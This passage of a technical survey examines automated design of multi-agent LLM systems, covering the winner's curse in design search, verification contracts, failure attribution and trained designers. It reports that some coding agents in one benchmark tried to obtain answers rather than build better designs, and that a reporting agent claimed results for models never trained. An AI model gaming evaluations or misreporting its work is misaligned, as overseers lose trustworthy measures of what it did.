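√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. A given candidate has only about an 8% chance of scoring 77 or more. If the errors are independent, though, the chance that at least one of the thirty does so is about 90%. The highest of thirty independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.04 standard errors above the mean, so

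expected best score ≈ 70 + 2.04 × 4.6 ≈ 79.

The winner scores 79% in the search, about 9 points above its true performance. The search has not found a better design, since any of the other 29 candidates would do equally well.

This effect is called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same calculation to systems that keep a change whenever it scores better. The multiplier grows slowly as the search gets longer, from 1.03 for 4 candidates to 1.77 for 16. Using 400 questions instead of 100 halves the error in the example.

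The remedy is to test the winner on questions that played no part in choosing it. Its luck with those 100 questions does not carry over to new ones, so on average the new score will be 70%. This works only if nobody uses the new score to choose a design. If the researchers run all thirty candidates on the test set and report the best, the test set becomes a second validation set. Hu and colleagues did something like this on ARC, where they picked three designs for further experiments by their test accuracy. The best of these scored 13.7%, against 8.0% for the best hand-made design, and that gap probably overstates its advantage.

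AFlow runs each candidate five times to average out the randomness in the model's replies. This doesn't solve the problem either, because a workflow that happens to suit the validation questions will score well on them in every run.

Real searches differ from the example in ways that mostly make the error smaller. Equally good candidates are the worst case. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomised experiments, found that the bias is largest with small samples and near-ties and shrinks when one option is clearly better. The candidates in a real search also answer the same questions, so an easy sample raises all thirty scores together and does not affect which candidate wins. In *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated machine learning, the measured bias was 0.27 points, while a formula for independent errors allowed up to 1.30. Part of that gap exists because the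 two figures measure slightly different things.

A search loop, however, keeps reusing the same questions, and the meta-agent builds on designs that won partly by luck. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds. With 16 validation questions, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on unused questions, compared with 1 to 5 points above when there were 256. After the first rewrite, most proposed changes made things worse. Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't reliably improve the end result. Setting aside 64 questions for a final check removed the bias on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

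Meta Agent Search itself shows the effect. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) repeated the search with similar models, 30 rounds and, for most benchmarks, 128 search questions. On MMLU, the winning designs scored 75–77% during the search and 66–68% on the test, a drop of 8 to 11 points. The formula above predicts a drop of about 8 points for 30 equally good candidates and 128 questions. On DROP, scores hardly fell, so the size of the error is difficult to predict for a particular task.

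### Whether the archive helps

El and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the meta-agent learns from its archive. They compared three versions of the search that differed only in which earlier designs the meta-agent could read. The table gives averages over four benchmarks and three runs.

| What the meta-agent reads | Winner's score in the search | Winner's score on the test |
|---|---|---|
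| Every design so far, as in Meta Agent Search | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting designs | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

The best starting design scored 49.0 on the test, so searching helped, but using the full archive was worse than using no memory. This casts doubt on Hu and colleagues' explanation that the growing archive led to the progress on ARC. They also reported better results than El and colleagues got by repeating the same kind of search, with 53.4% on MGSM compared with 41.2%.

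El and colleagues conclude that it is better to show the meta-agent only the best designs so far. That version scored slightly higher than the one without memory during the search but slightly lower on the test, and with only three runs the difference on the test means little. The experiment does support the claim that choosing from thirty independent attempts works about as well as a search that learns from earlier ones.

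A search might still be worthwhile if it produced designs with different strengths, so that a dispatcher could send each question to the right one. El and colleagues found that the designs mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, especially when the meta-agent read only the best designs so far. On average, 94% to 96% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 90 designs. This is weak evidence of untapped ability, because MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, and 90 designs guessing at random would between them also get almost every question right.

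### When a search pays for itself

A search costs money once, and every use of the design costs money again. El and colleagues write the total cost of answering n questions as

C₀ + n · Cᵢ,

where C₀ is the cost of the search, including all the test runs, and Cᵢ is the cost of one answer. They then ask when a correct answer from the new design becomes cheaper than one from a ready-made design. Let the ready-made design cost a per answer and be right with probability p, and let the new one cost b and be right with probability q. The new design is cheaper per correct answer if

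(C₀ + n · b) / (n · q) < a / p, which means n > C₀ / (a · q/p − b).

If a · q/p is no larger than b, the search never pays, however many questions there are.

Suppose a ready-made refund desk costs 10 cents per request and decides 80% of requests correctly, and a $300 search finds one that decides 90% correctly. If the new desk costs 9 cents per request, the cost per correct decision falls from 12.5 to 10 cents, and the search pays for itself after about 13,300 requests. If the new desk costs 12 cents per request, the cost per correct decision rises to 13.3 cents, and the search never pays for itself. In the experiments of El and colleagues, the new designs usually cost more to run than the ready-made ones. The search paid for itself on only two of the four benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, after about 15,000 questions, and only in the version without memory.

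This warning is useful, but the test was narrow. The ready-made designs were free because other researchers had already published them, and a shop with unusual needs might have to pay someone to design one. The formula also counts a wrong answer as wasted, with no further cost. If a wrong refund decision costs the shop $5, the 12-cent desk saves 50 cents per request in mistakes and costs 2 cents more to run. The search then pays for itself after 625 requests, or less than two weeks at 400 requests a week. These savings depend on the improvement from 80% to 90% being real, since the 9-point gain in the selection example would have looked almost as good and saved nothing.

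### What later systems changed

Several later systems are more selective about what the meta-agent reads. *HyEvo* (2026) gives it one parent design to improve, plus a few references chosen to include both the best designs and some very different ones. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026), which searches for ways to give agents a memory, favours designs that score well but that the meta-agent has seldom drawn on. It also supplies logs from the tests, which Hu and colleagues had listed as future work. *MetaShare* (2026) also shows the meta-agent which changes helped in other branches of the search. Apart from that, the meta-agent's basic instruction is one line inviting it to modify any part of the code.

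AFlow's successors mostly change its building blocks and its feedback. *A²Flow* (2025) replaces AFlow's fixed list of operators with operators that adapt themselves. *FlowScout* (2026) extends tree search to agents that use tools, and keeps the visit counts and average scores of the textbook method. It also chooses each change according to what went wrong. For example, if a workflow calls a tool with invalid inputs, the next change may revise the prompt that produces those inputs.

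Better models have not made the problem easy. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build the best agent they could for tasks in maths, science and programming. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which are far stronger than anything available to Hu and colleagues in 2024. The agents could test their designs on a development set, but the final test stayed hidden until time was up, to guard against the winner's curse. Their designs rarely performed as well as those by human engineers, and results varied widely from run to run. Some agents tried to obtain the answers instead of building a better design. Newer models may do better, but one successful search would be weak evidence of that because runs vary so much.

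Other researchers have tried to avoid a long search for each new task. One way is to train the designer beforehand, as FlowReasoner does with reinforcement learning (*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, 2026). *MetaGen* (2026) adjusts roles and links while the system works, and needs no training to do so. It used 85% to 91% fewer tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) than four earlier multi-agent systems. *Meta-Agent* (2026) replaces repeated scoring with planning and checks during construction. It beat a strong automated-design baseline on five of six benchmarks, and by an average of 2.4 points across all six.

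## Meta-Agent: building an organisation and verifying it as it is built

AFlow and Meta Agent Search score each design on a set of questions with known answers. A new refund desk has no such set, so its owner might prefer a meta-agent that looks for faults in the design itself. MetaAgent (2025) writes an organisation as a finite state machine, simplifies it before the first run, and lets agents send faulty work back. Meta-Agent (2026) goes further by checking each worker agent before the organisation starts and each result before the next agent receives it.

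### Sending work back

In MetaAgent (2025), a designer model first writes the agents, with a name, instructions and tools for each. It then writes the states and the conditions for moving between them. Its prompt asks for one initial state, at least one final state, and a way out of every other state. For software development, Zhang and colleagues show a machine with a requirements agent, a developer and a tester. In shortened form, its transitions are:

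```
requirements → code   if the requirements are clear and the design is robust
code → test           if the code is clean, efficient and functional
test → submit         if the software works and the metrics are reported
test → code           if the software fails the test
```

The last line is a traceback, a return to an earlier state. The developer is a listener of the test state, so it has the tester's report when the work comes back. Tracebacks exist only where the designer model added them in advance. This design has none from the test state to the requirements, so a tester that finds a fault in the requirements can only send the work to the developer.

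The example also mistakenly requires the tester to report metrics such as an F1 score on a test dataset, which makes sense for a machine-learning model but not for a game of Snake. The request for a software organisation didn't mention datasets, so the designer model probably carried this requirement over from another task. A short program could confirm that the machine has one initial state, but it would not detect this mistake.

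Merging states can also remove a check on an agent's work. For a task that involved training a machine-learning model, the first design had five agents in a row, which prepared the data, chose a model, trained it, evaluated it and wrote a report. After merging, one agent did the first four steps and a second wrote the report. The merging prompt covers whether two roles are distinct, whether they need to exchange information, and whether their tools overlap, but not whether one agent is there to check the other. On the refund desk, merging the reviewer with the payer would leave one agent approving its own payments.

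Zhang and colleagues show a run of the merged design on Titanic passenger data. The first agent trained a random forest model and measured an accuracy of 83.24%. The reporting agent then listed accuracies for five models and named gradient boosting as the best, with 83%. The log has no record of any model except the random forest being trained. No verifier caught this, because the report was the final state and had no exit conditions to check. A benchmark that checked only the best accuracy would also miss it, since the random forest's measured accuracy rounds to 83%.

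### How well the state machines worked

Using GPT-4o both to design the organisations and to run their agents, MetaAgent (2025) produced organisations that came close to the best hand-made ones or beat them. On five machine-learning tasks, MetaAgent scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.86 for Data Interpreter, which was hand-designed for such work. On five programming tasks with four checks each, MetaAgent's programs passed 17 of the 20 checks, while those of the hand-designed MetaGPT passed 7. MetaAgent also led on two text tasks. It scored 0.86 for stories that had to contain the answers to a list of questions, compared with 0.79 for SPP, an earlier automatic method. On GPQA, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the best prompting method.

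The next table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues removed one feature at a time. They did not test the coding tasks without tools.

| Version | Machine learning | Software | Stories | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| No return to earlier states | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| No merging of states | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| No tools | – | – | 0.79 | 0.52 |

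Without returns, the software score fell to 0.35, the same as MetaGPT, whose agents also work in a fixed line. The match is partly luck, since there were only 20 checks, but it makes sense that programmers need to hear about bugs. On the text tasks, most of the advantage came from tools. Without a search engine and a code interpreter, the generated organisations only equalled SPP on stories and fell behind simpler methods on GPQA.

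The quality of the designer model mattered as well. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the designer, the average over the five machine-learning tasks fell from 0.83 to 0.46, and when it replaced GPT-4o as the worker, the average fell to 0.31. (These averages follow from the scores for each task. The printed ones, 0.39 and 0.26, seem to divide by six instead of five.)

### From a request to four agents

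In *Meta-Agent*, Andy Xu and Yu-Wing Tai add a separate test of whether each agent does what its role requires, which MetaAgent (2025) lacks. They trace the construction of an organisation that completes Python functions. The user supplies a function's first line and a description of what it should do, and wants only the finished code in return.

An analysis step turns the request into a goal and a list of constraints, and searches the web for typical examples. A planner then divides the work among four agents:

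- an analyst, which turns the description into precise rules and lists special cases such as an empty list
- a strategist, which chooses an algorithm
- a coder, which writes the function
- an auditor, which passes or fails the code

Each agent receives the output of all the earlier ones, so the graph has six arrows but the agents can run in only one order. The planner's organisations for competition maths and reading comprehension also had four agents working one after another. Although the planner writes a new design for each kind of task, the designs may vary less than the tasks do.

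Before writing each agent's code, the system runs a web search to give the agent the knowledge it needs, a step Xu and Tai call grounding. For the function task, the top results were the developer pages of commercial language models, which are very unlikely to have helped with interpreting a function's description. The earlier search for examples was more relevant, perhaps too relevant, because it found problems from HumanEval, one of the benchmarks on which Xu and Tai test the system. These included the function they use to demonstrate the system.

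The analysis, planning and search took 13 minutes for the function task. The maths organisation took 19 minutes, including eight for verification. This is a short time if the same organisation then handles thousands of cases, though Xu and Tai don't report token use.

### Contracts between agents

The planner gives each agent a contract, which lists what the agent receives, what it must hand on, and how to recognise a good result. A shortened version of the strategist's contract looks like this:

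```
receives:   parameters, return type, rules, special cases
hands on:   algorithm, data structures, step-by-step plan,
            a way to handle each special case
must:       cover every special case that the analyst listed
must not:   write any Python code
```

Contracts make some faults visible before anything runs. Let Iⱼ be the set of inputs that agent j expects, U what the user supplies, and Oᵢ the set of outputs of agent i. Then every agent j should satisfy

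Iⱼ ⊆ U ∪ (the union of Oᵢ over all agents i that send to j).

In words, an agent should expect only what somebody gives it. A program can check this in an instant if the names match.

The published contracts fail this check. The coder expects a "spec_document" from the analyst, but none of the seven outputs in the analyst's contract has that name. The auditor must fail any code whose first line differs from the original by even one character, but its inputs do not include the original line. The running system may pass whole outputs and the user's request to every agent, in which case the organisation works but its contracts describe it inaccurately.

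A contract that required the number of values along with their mean would have prevented the wrong average in the example from Lin and colleagues.

### What the checks consist of

The system generates a Python module for each agent and checks it in two ways. The static check, which a program can do, confirms that the code has the right structure and interface and that the agent starts without errors. In the behavioural check, a verifier model predicts how the agent would respond to sample inputs, without observing it run, and judges whether the outputs would meet the contract.

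Each rejection has a type that determines what the system does next. If the agent does not follow its specification, the system rewrites the code. If the agent lacks knowledge, the system repeats the search, and if the contract is at fault, it returns to the planner. Each agent gets up to three passes. The verifier rejected the first version of the analyst because it returned free text instead of the separate fields that its contract requires and the next agent depends on.

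The maths organisation had a classifier, whose job was to name the subject of a problem without solving it. The verifier rejected the classifier three times, and in the first and third passes its instructions still told it to solve the problem. Xu and Tai fairly present this as proof that the verifier can detect a confused role. But they then show the organisation running with a classifier that behaves correctly, and do not explain how it was corrected after failing all three of its allowed passes. If the system admits an agent after the last rejection, a "verified" agent has been checked but has not necessarily passed.

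Checking continues while the agents work. After each agent finishes, a verifier compares its output with the contract, and the next agent receives only output that passes. A program could check some of the contract's rules, such as whether a field is present, but others need judgement, such as whether the analyst has listed every special case that the description implies. The auditor also has to rely on judgement, because it can search the web and write files but cannot run code. In the demonstration, the finished function was first run in the benchmark's hidden tests, after the auditor had passed it.

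### Local, upstream and structural errors

When an output fails a check, the system first decides where the error came from. For example, the demonstration function should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, but the coder might also accept numbers whose distance exactly equals the threshold.

If the analyst noted that the distance must be strictly smaller and the coder ignored this, the error is local, and the coder tries again with feedback. If the analyst never mentioned it, the error is upstream, and the system reruns the analyst and then the coder.

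A structural error is a mistake in how the work is divided, so the agents doing the work cannot correct it. On the refund desk, the owner might want the $200 limit to cover all refunds on an order, but the reviewer's contract might include only the current request and not earlier refunds. The reviewer would then approve two $150 refunds on the same order, however many times it retried. The meta-agent has to redesign that part of the organisation, for example by having the intake agent pass on the order's refund history.

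The cost of a repair grows with the distance to the cause. If cₖ is the cost of running agent k once, then

- a local repair at agent i costs cᵢ
- an upstream repair costs cⱼ + cᵢ, where j is the agent at fault, plus the cost of any agents in between that used its output
- a structural repair costs the new planning, searching, code generation and checking, plus the cost of running the affected agents again.

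Xu and Tai mention only agents i and j in the upstream case, but in their example the strategist also read the faulty analysis, so it should run again too. Structural repairs take much longer than the others. Planning and searching took 11 minutes for the function task, although a repair may involve only part of the graph.

These savings depend on finding the right cause. If the system treats an upstream error as local, the coder will keep working from the same faulty analysis. Xu and Tai give no figures for how often the system identifies the cause correctly or recovers from an error. In one of their illustrations, a strategist sorts the numbers first, which is a good way to solve this problem because it puts the two closest numbers next to each other. Xu and Tai call the algorithm unsuitable because sorting destroys the order of the pairs, and a verifier that reasoned in the same way would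 send back a correct plan.

Other research suggests that finding the cause is hard even for much newer models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the logs of failed runs and asked them to identify the earliest step that caused the failure.

| Model | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step | Long logs: right agent | Long logs: right step |
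|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The short logs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29. The scores on long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so the sample was probably very small. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly reports that every method it tested was much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

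Meta-Agent (2026) has an easier task because it only has to identify the agent at fault, and it looks for the error as soon as a check fails. It should therefore do better than these figures, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Results on six benchmarks

Xu and Tai compared their system with AFlow on the same test questions, using GPT-4o-mini to answer them in both cases. The scores are percentages.

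| Benchmark | AFlow | Meta-Agent (2026) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 80.6 | 82.7 | +2.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 94.7 | 96.0 | +1.3 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 73.5 | 69.5 | −4.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 83.4 | 84.6 | +1.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.5 | 93.7 | +0.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 56.2 | 69.6 | +13.4 |
| Average | 80.3 | 82.7 | +2.4 |

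The average gain of 2.4 points comes almost entirely from MATH. Over the other five benchmarks, the average lead is 0.2 points. Xu and Tai ran their system once and copied AFlow's scores from the AFlow paper, so the leads of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The gain on MATH is too large for that. Xu and Tai attribute it to having separate agents for the calculation, the checking and the final answer. Another possible explanation is that the agents found solutions online. Two of the four agents in the maths organisation that Xu and Tai trace could search the web, where public benchmark problems and their solutions are easy to find. A run without web search would show how much this mattered.

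On HotpotQA, the system scored lower than AFlow and barely higher than the best hand-made prompting method, which scored 69.2. Xu and Tai acknowledge that generated organisations may do worse than those designed by experts in the field, and they hope to add some domain knowledge in future. That limitation does not explain why the system scored lower than AFlow, because AFlow's workflows are also generated.

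Xu and Tai also removed parts of the construction process one at a time, on DROP only. The score fell by 2.4 points without the analysis of the request, 3.5 without planning, 5.5 without the search and 7.1 without verification. They conclude that verification matters most, and on this benchmark it seems to. But without verification, building an organisation worked less well than using a single model that reasons step by step (75.6 against 78.5).

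When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-4o-mini throughout, the average rose to 87.9. Xu and Tai take this as evidence that the generated workflows transfer between models, but the evidence is weak because Sonnet 4.6 also did the planning and may have produced different workflows. A comparison with a single call to Sonnet 4.6 would also have been useful.

### Permissions and side effects

None of the checks Xu and Tai describe is specifically about permissions. The user's request for the maths organisation ended with an instruction to use pure reasoning and no tools. The analysis step recorded this as a constraint, but the planner still gave web search to the classifier and the solution checker, and a file-creation tool to a fourth agent that formatted the answer. When the verifier rejected the classifier for the second time, it flagged the format of the web-search tool as wrong, but not the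 classifier's access to the tool.

In the function organisation, the verifier criticised the analyst for having web search and never using it. The analyst's contract listed web search as required, so a rewrite that satisfied the verifier would have made the agent use the tool, whereas the principle of least privilege would suggest removing it.

A contract can forbid an action, as when the contract for the agent that solves maths problems forbids it to use tools. However, the system checks an agent's output after the agent has finished, when an action may already have taken effect. Suppose the payer on the refund desk sends a customer $80 and then returns a confirmation with a missing field. The check fails, the system classifies the error as local, and the payer tries again, so the customer may receive $160. This problem could not arise in the benchmarks, where an agent that repeats its work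 only produces more text. To prevent it on the refund desk, the payment service would have to refuse a second payment for the same request.

### Checks written as code

Ordinary programs can do more of the checking if the work has a regular form. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which three meta-agents plan and supervise the processing of data tables. They create worker agents whose contracts specify columns, data types, permitted values and whether the number of rows may change. The system runs each worker's code on samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 rows before running it on the full table. A monitor then applies fixed rules to the results without calling a language model. If repairs to the code keep failing, the system revises the plan, much as Meta-Agent (2026) does after a structural error.

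One task was to average a measure of geomagnetic activity from three data files. The files had no column names, so the program used the first row of data as names and then matched the rows wrongly. The resulting table was valid and caused no error message, but it had 260 times as many rows as it should have. The monitor caught this in the sample of 100 rows because one of its rules warns when a table grows more than fivefold. The system then rewrote the step correctly. Khurana argues that a model reviewing its own output would have missed the fault, though a careful model might have noticed that the column names were data.

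Fixed rules catch only the faults that somebody has anticipated. The monitor warns when a step removes at least 30% of the rows, so it does not flag a filter that removes the wrong 20%. Khurana therefore does not guarantee that a result is correct when there is no known answer to compare it with.

Khurana's system also has a language model criticise each plan before the workers start, which made results worse on simple tasks. The system answered 61 of 100 database queries correctly with the criticism and 68 without it. Repeated runs of the full system varied by a few points, so part of the gap may be chance, but a similar gap appeared when Khurana switched off the repair of faulty code. The critic tended to raise unlikely special cases, and the resulting rewrites introduced errors into correct plans. Khurana recommends reserving the criticism for complex, multi-stage tasks. Many refund requests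 are closer to the simple queries, so the shop owner should test whether a second model's opinion improves the decisions before adding one.

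## Training a model to design organisations

The designers described so far are general-purpose language models that follow a prompt. Meta Agent Search and AFlow use earlier attempts only within one search, so a search for the next kind of task starts from scratch. Training stores what is learned from earlier attempts in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer trains the designer once, and it can then write organisations for new tasks without a long search.

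Training also suits a designer that writes a new organisation for each request, because a single request doesn't come with the sample questions a search needs. Openly available models seem to need the training most. Gao and colleagues found that without training, these models often wrote faulty workflows unless they started from an existing one.

### FlowReasoner

Gao and colleagues trained FlowReasoner, published in April 2025, in three stages. They first had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, design systems for programming problems over several rounds, showing it the results of each round, which produced about 1,400 examples. They then fine-tuned two smaller models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate the examples. The last stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several designs for the same problem and training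 makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

The three terms in the reward for each round are the share of tests the solution passes, the complexity of the code, and the diversity of the workflow. The paper's abstract lists efficiency instead of diversity.

With OpenAI's o1-mini as the worker, the larger FlowReasoner solved 81.9% of the problems in three programming benchmarks. A plain call to o1-mini solved 71.4%, and MaAS, an earlier system that learns to pick a design for each question, solved 76.8%. Most of FlowReasoner's advantage came from imitating DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning added 1.6 points to the smaller model's score and only 0.4 to the larger one's.

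FlowReasoner's lead over MaAS may also be due to its worker model. MaAS and AFlow kept their original settings, and AFlow's scores here are close to those it gets with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. When FlowReasoner used GPT-4o-mini as its worker, it scored slightly below MaAS on all three benchmarks.

FlowReasoner also revises each workflow over ten rounds, using feedback from tests for the specific problem. If the same tests determine the final score, part of the gain comes from using them during revision. This feedback isn't available for tasks that come without tests, such as handling a refund request.

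### Training the designer and the workers together

FlowReasoner's workers are not trained, so a design that relies on a skill they lack will fail. *MetaAgent-X* (May 2026) describes a way to train both the designer and the workers. For each problem, a designer policy writes a short Python program that specifies the agents, their instructions and tools, and the order in which they work. An executor policy then acts as all of those agents. (A policy is whatever determines the next output, in this case a language model.) In the main experiments, one Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters serves as both policies, with different instructions for each.

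The objective is the average reward over designs and over runs of those designs:

J = E over d ~ π_D(· | q) of [ E over e ~ π_E(· | q, d) of R(q, d, e) ],

where q is the problem, d is the design, e is everything that happens in the run, and π_D and π_E are the two policies. The reward is

R = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × (a score for format).

A program compares maths answers with the known solution, and code must pass every hidden test. The format score depends on whether the final answer is readable and whether messages between agents contain only what the next agent needs.

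As with FlowReasoner, training starts with imitation. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote and ran workflows based on templates, such as a solver with a critic, or several solvers with a judge. The researchers kept only the runs that reached the correct answer, which left about 3,000 examples for the designer and 8,000 for the executor.

### Was it the design or the execution?

When an organisation fails, the designer may have written a bad plan, or the agents may have carried out a good plan badly. If training penalises the wrong one, it makes that one worse. To address this, MetaAgent-X writes four designs for each problem and runs each design four times.

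Suppose the four designs succeed in 3, 2, 2 and 1 of their four runs, and every run earns the same format score. Leaving out the format score, the designs average 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the mean of these averages is 0.5. A design's advantage is its average minus this mean, so the shared format score cancels out.

| Design | Successes | Average | Advantage | Advantage divided by standard deviation |
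|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +1.41 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.41 |

For a single run, the gap between its result and the overall mean splits into two parts:

run − overall mean = (design's average − overall mean) + (run − design's average).

The first part is the design's contribution and the second is the execution's. For the failed run of design A, this gives −0.5 = 0.25 − 0.75. The design was better than average, so the failure came from the execution. For a failed run of design D, it gives −0.5 = −0.25 − 0.25, so the design and the execution contributed equally to the failure.

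The scheme in *MetaAgent-X* differs from this in two ways. For the designer, it divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the four averages, which is about 0.18 here. The last column of the table shows the results. The advantage then depends on how large a design's gap from the mean is relative to the spread of the averages, not on the absolute gap. If the designs had succeeded in 2, 2, 2 and 1 runs, the last one would get −1.73, a larger penalty than design D gets, even though it succeeded in only one run fewer than the others.

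For the executor, the scheme compares each run with all the runs for the same problem instead of subtracting the design's average. If each run involves the same number of agents, the mean and standard deviation in the example are both 0.5, so every success counts as +1 and every failure as −1. Agents that failed under the poor design D therefore get the same penalty as those that failed under design A. All agents in a run also share one result, so a critic that contributed nothing to a correct answer still gets credit for it.

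Four runs give only a rough estimate of a design's success rate. If all four designs had a true success rate of 50%, each average would typically be off by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4) = 0.25, which is as far as A and D are from the mean. The four designs in the example could therefore be equally good. Such errors partly cancel out over thousands of problems, and more runs per design reduce them. A test with eight designs and one run each gave 33% accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem maths competition, compared with 40% for the four-by-four scheme. The difference is two problems, and the four-by-four scheme used twice as many runs.

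The boundary between design and execution isn't sharp. In one published example, a problem about a lottery, the designer chose a single agent and wrote into its instructions which two probabilities to divide and how to calculate them. This left the agent little to do except the arithmetic, so a reward for the design is mostly a reward for solving the problem.

### Learning by turns

Each policy also changes the conditions under which the other learns. For example, the designer may stop creating critics just after the executor has learned to work with one. MetaAgent-X therefore trains them alternately, 30 steps at a time, starting with the executor.

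The researchers also tried training on only one role's output, and on both at once. The table gives average scores in percent for the 8-billion model. (The first row follows from the scores for each benchmark.)

| What the model learns from | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.3 | 27.0 |
| Then the designer's output only | 38.6 | 27.5 |
| Then the executor's output only | 39.6 | 30.7 |
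| Then both at once | 36.7 | 25.2 |
| Then each in turn | 44.8 | 32.0 |

Training the model on the two roles in turn raised its scores by 7.5 points on maths and 5 on code, more than the combined gains from training on each role alone. Training on both roles at once improved the model quickly, but its output then degraded into repeated, meaningless text. Switching roles at every step also made the model collapse, after about 150 steps.

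*MetaAgent-X* presents the one-sided results as evidence that an unchanging designer or executor limits the whole system. That is plausible, but the two roles share weights, so training on one role's output also changes the other. A stricter test would use two separate models and freeze one of them.

Over six maths and programming benchmarks, the full system did better on average than every method in the comparison. Some of the averages are:

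| Method | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no further training | 21.4 | 27.2 |
| One agent, reinforcement learning | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| AFlow | 22.5 | 24.1 |
| MaAS | 24.0 | 32.2 |
| MetaAgent-X, imitation only | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| MetaAgent-X, full training | 34.2 | 38.3 |

The most useful comparison is with the single agent trained by reinforcement learning on the same mix of problems, which MetaAgent-X beat by about 5 and 9 points. However, an organisation usually makes several model calls where the single agent makes one, and the single agent apparently had no examples from DeepSeek-V3.2 to imitate. Nobody knows how much of the lead would remain if the single agent had the same amount of computation and the same examples. The advertised gain of "up to 21.7%" is the lead over an untrained single agent on AIME 2024, where MaAS scored higher than MetaAgent-X (45.8%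 against 40.0%).

### Choosing a workflow at each stage

MetaAgent-X settles the design before the work starts, so it cannot be changed in response to what the agents find. *EvoMAS* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a new workflow at each stage of the run. (This is a different Xu from the one who developed Meta-Agent.) A planner divides the task into subtasks, an evaluator judges the latest result, and ordinary code updates a written record of progress. A trained network, the adapter, reads this record and picks agents from a fixed pool of seven. The pool includes a web searcher, an agent that improves drafts, one that picks the most common of several answers, and one that ends the work.

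One question was how long Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the distance to the Moon at his marathon pace. The system looked up his pace in one stage and the distance in the next, then calculated the time.

In the main experiments, the adapter learns only from the final answer. If U is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each run changes the adapter's parameters in proportion to

U × Σₜ ∇ log P(Gₜ | sₜ),

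where Gₜ is the workflow chosen at stage t, sₜ is the record at that point, and ∇ gives the direction that makes the choice more likely. A success thus reinforces every workflow in the run, even one that wasted a stage, and a failure teaches nothing. On two sets of very hard tasks, this training never led to a success on the four held-out tasks in each set. Adding a reward for each stage, based on the evaluator's opinion, produced the first successes, but then the adapter is learning to satisfy another model.

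Using the full pool, EvoMAS averaged 65% over four sets of research and reasoning tasks, compared with 35% for MaAS and 30% for GPT-4o alone. Two of the sets had only ten tasks each, and the scores on the other two fit 9 and 14 tasks, so the totals were probably 27 of 43 for EvoMAS and 14 of 43 for MaAS. A gap this large is unlikely to be pure luck, but much of it may come from the tools. With a smaller pool of four agents, which lacked the web browser among others, EvoMAS averaged 45%. Comparing EvoMAS with a fixed workflow of the same seven agents would show how much the adapter's choices add.

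A fixed pool makes checking easier, because the adapter cannot invent an agent or give one a new tool. Seven agents can form 127 different groups, so there are 127³, or about two million, possible three-layer workflows. That is too many to read by hand, but a program could check them all and reject any in which the payer acts before the reviewer.

### Improving written principles

*Skill-MAS* (Lin, Yang and Qin, 2026) improves a document that the meta-agent reads before it designs anything, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. (Hehai Lin, the first author, is not the Lin of *From Agents to Edges*.) The document contains general principles for dividing up a task, defining the agents and arranging the workflow. This approach also works with large commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain.

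In each round, the system designs and runs an organisation five times for every task in a validation set. It then gives each task a priority,

p = ½(u + d),

where u measures how much the task's scores vary between runs and d how low they are on average, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the tasks with the highest priority, a model compares the better runs with the worse ones, looks for causes that several tasks share, and rewrites the principles. After the last round, the system keeps the version with the best validation score, and the final test uses other tasks.

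The average score over four benchmarks rose from 21.7% with the initial document to 29.5% with the improved one using Gemini 3.1 Flash, and from 19.6% to 27.6% using GPT-5.4 Nano. The best competing methods scored 21.3% and 24.8%, respectively. With Gemini, the organisations cost an average of $2.82 to run, compared with $0.44 for AFlow's.

The principles partly carry over to new settings. On VitaBench, a set of everyday tasks that require tools, principles that GPT-5.4 Nano had developed raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 9.5 points, as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own principles did. When both the model and the kind of task changed, the gains shrank to between 1 and 4 points. The method also depends on known answers. On one benchmark, the score fell from 27.4% to 22.0% when Lin and colleagues stopped using those answers to choose tasks to study.

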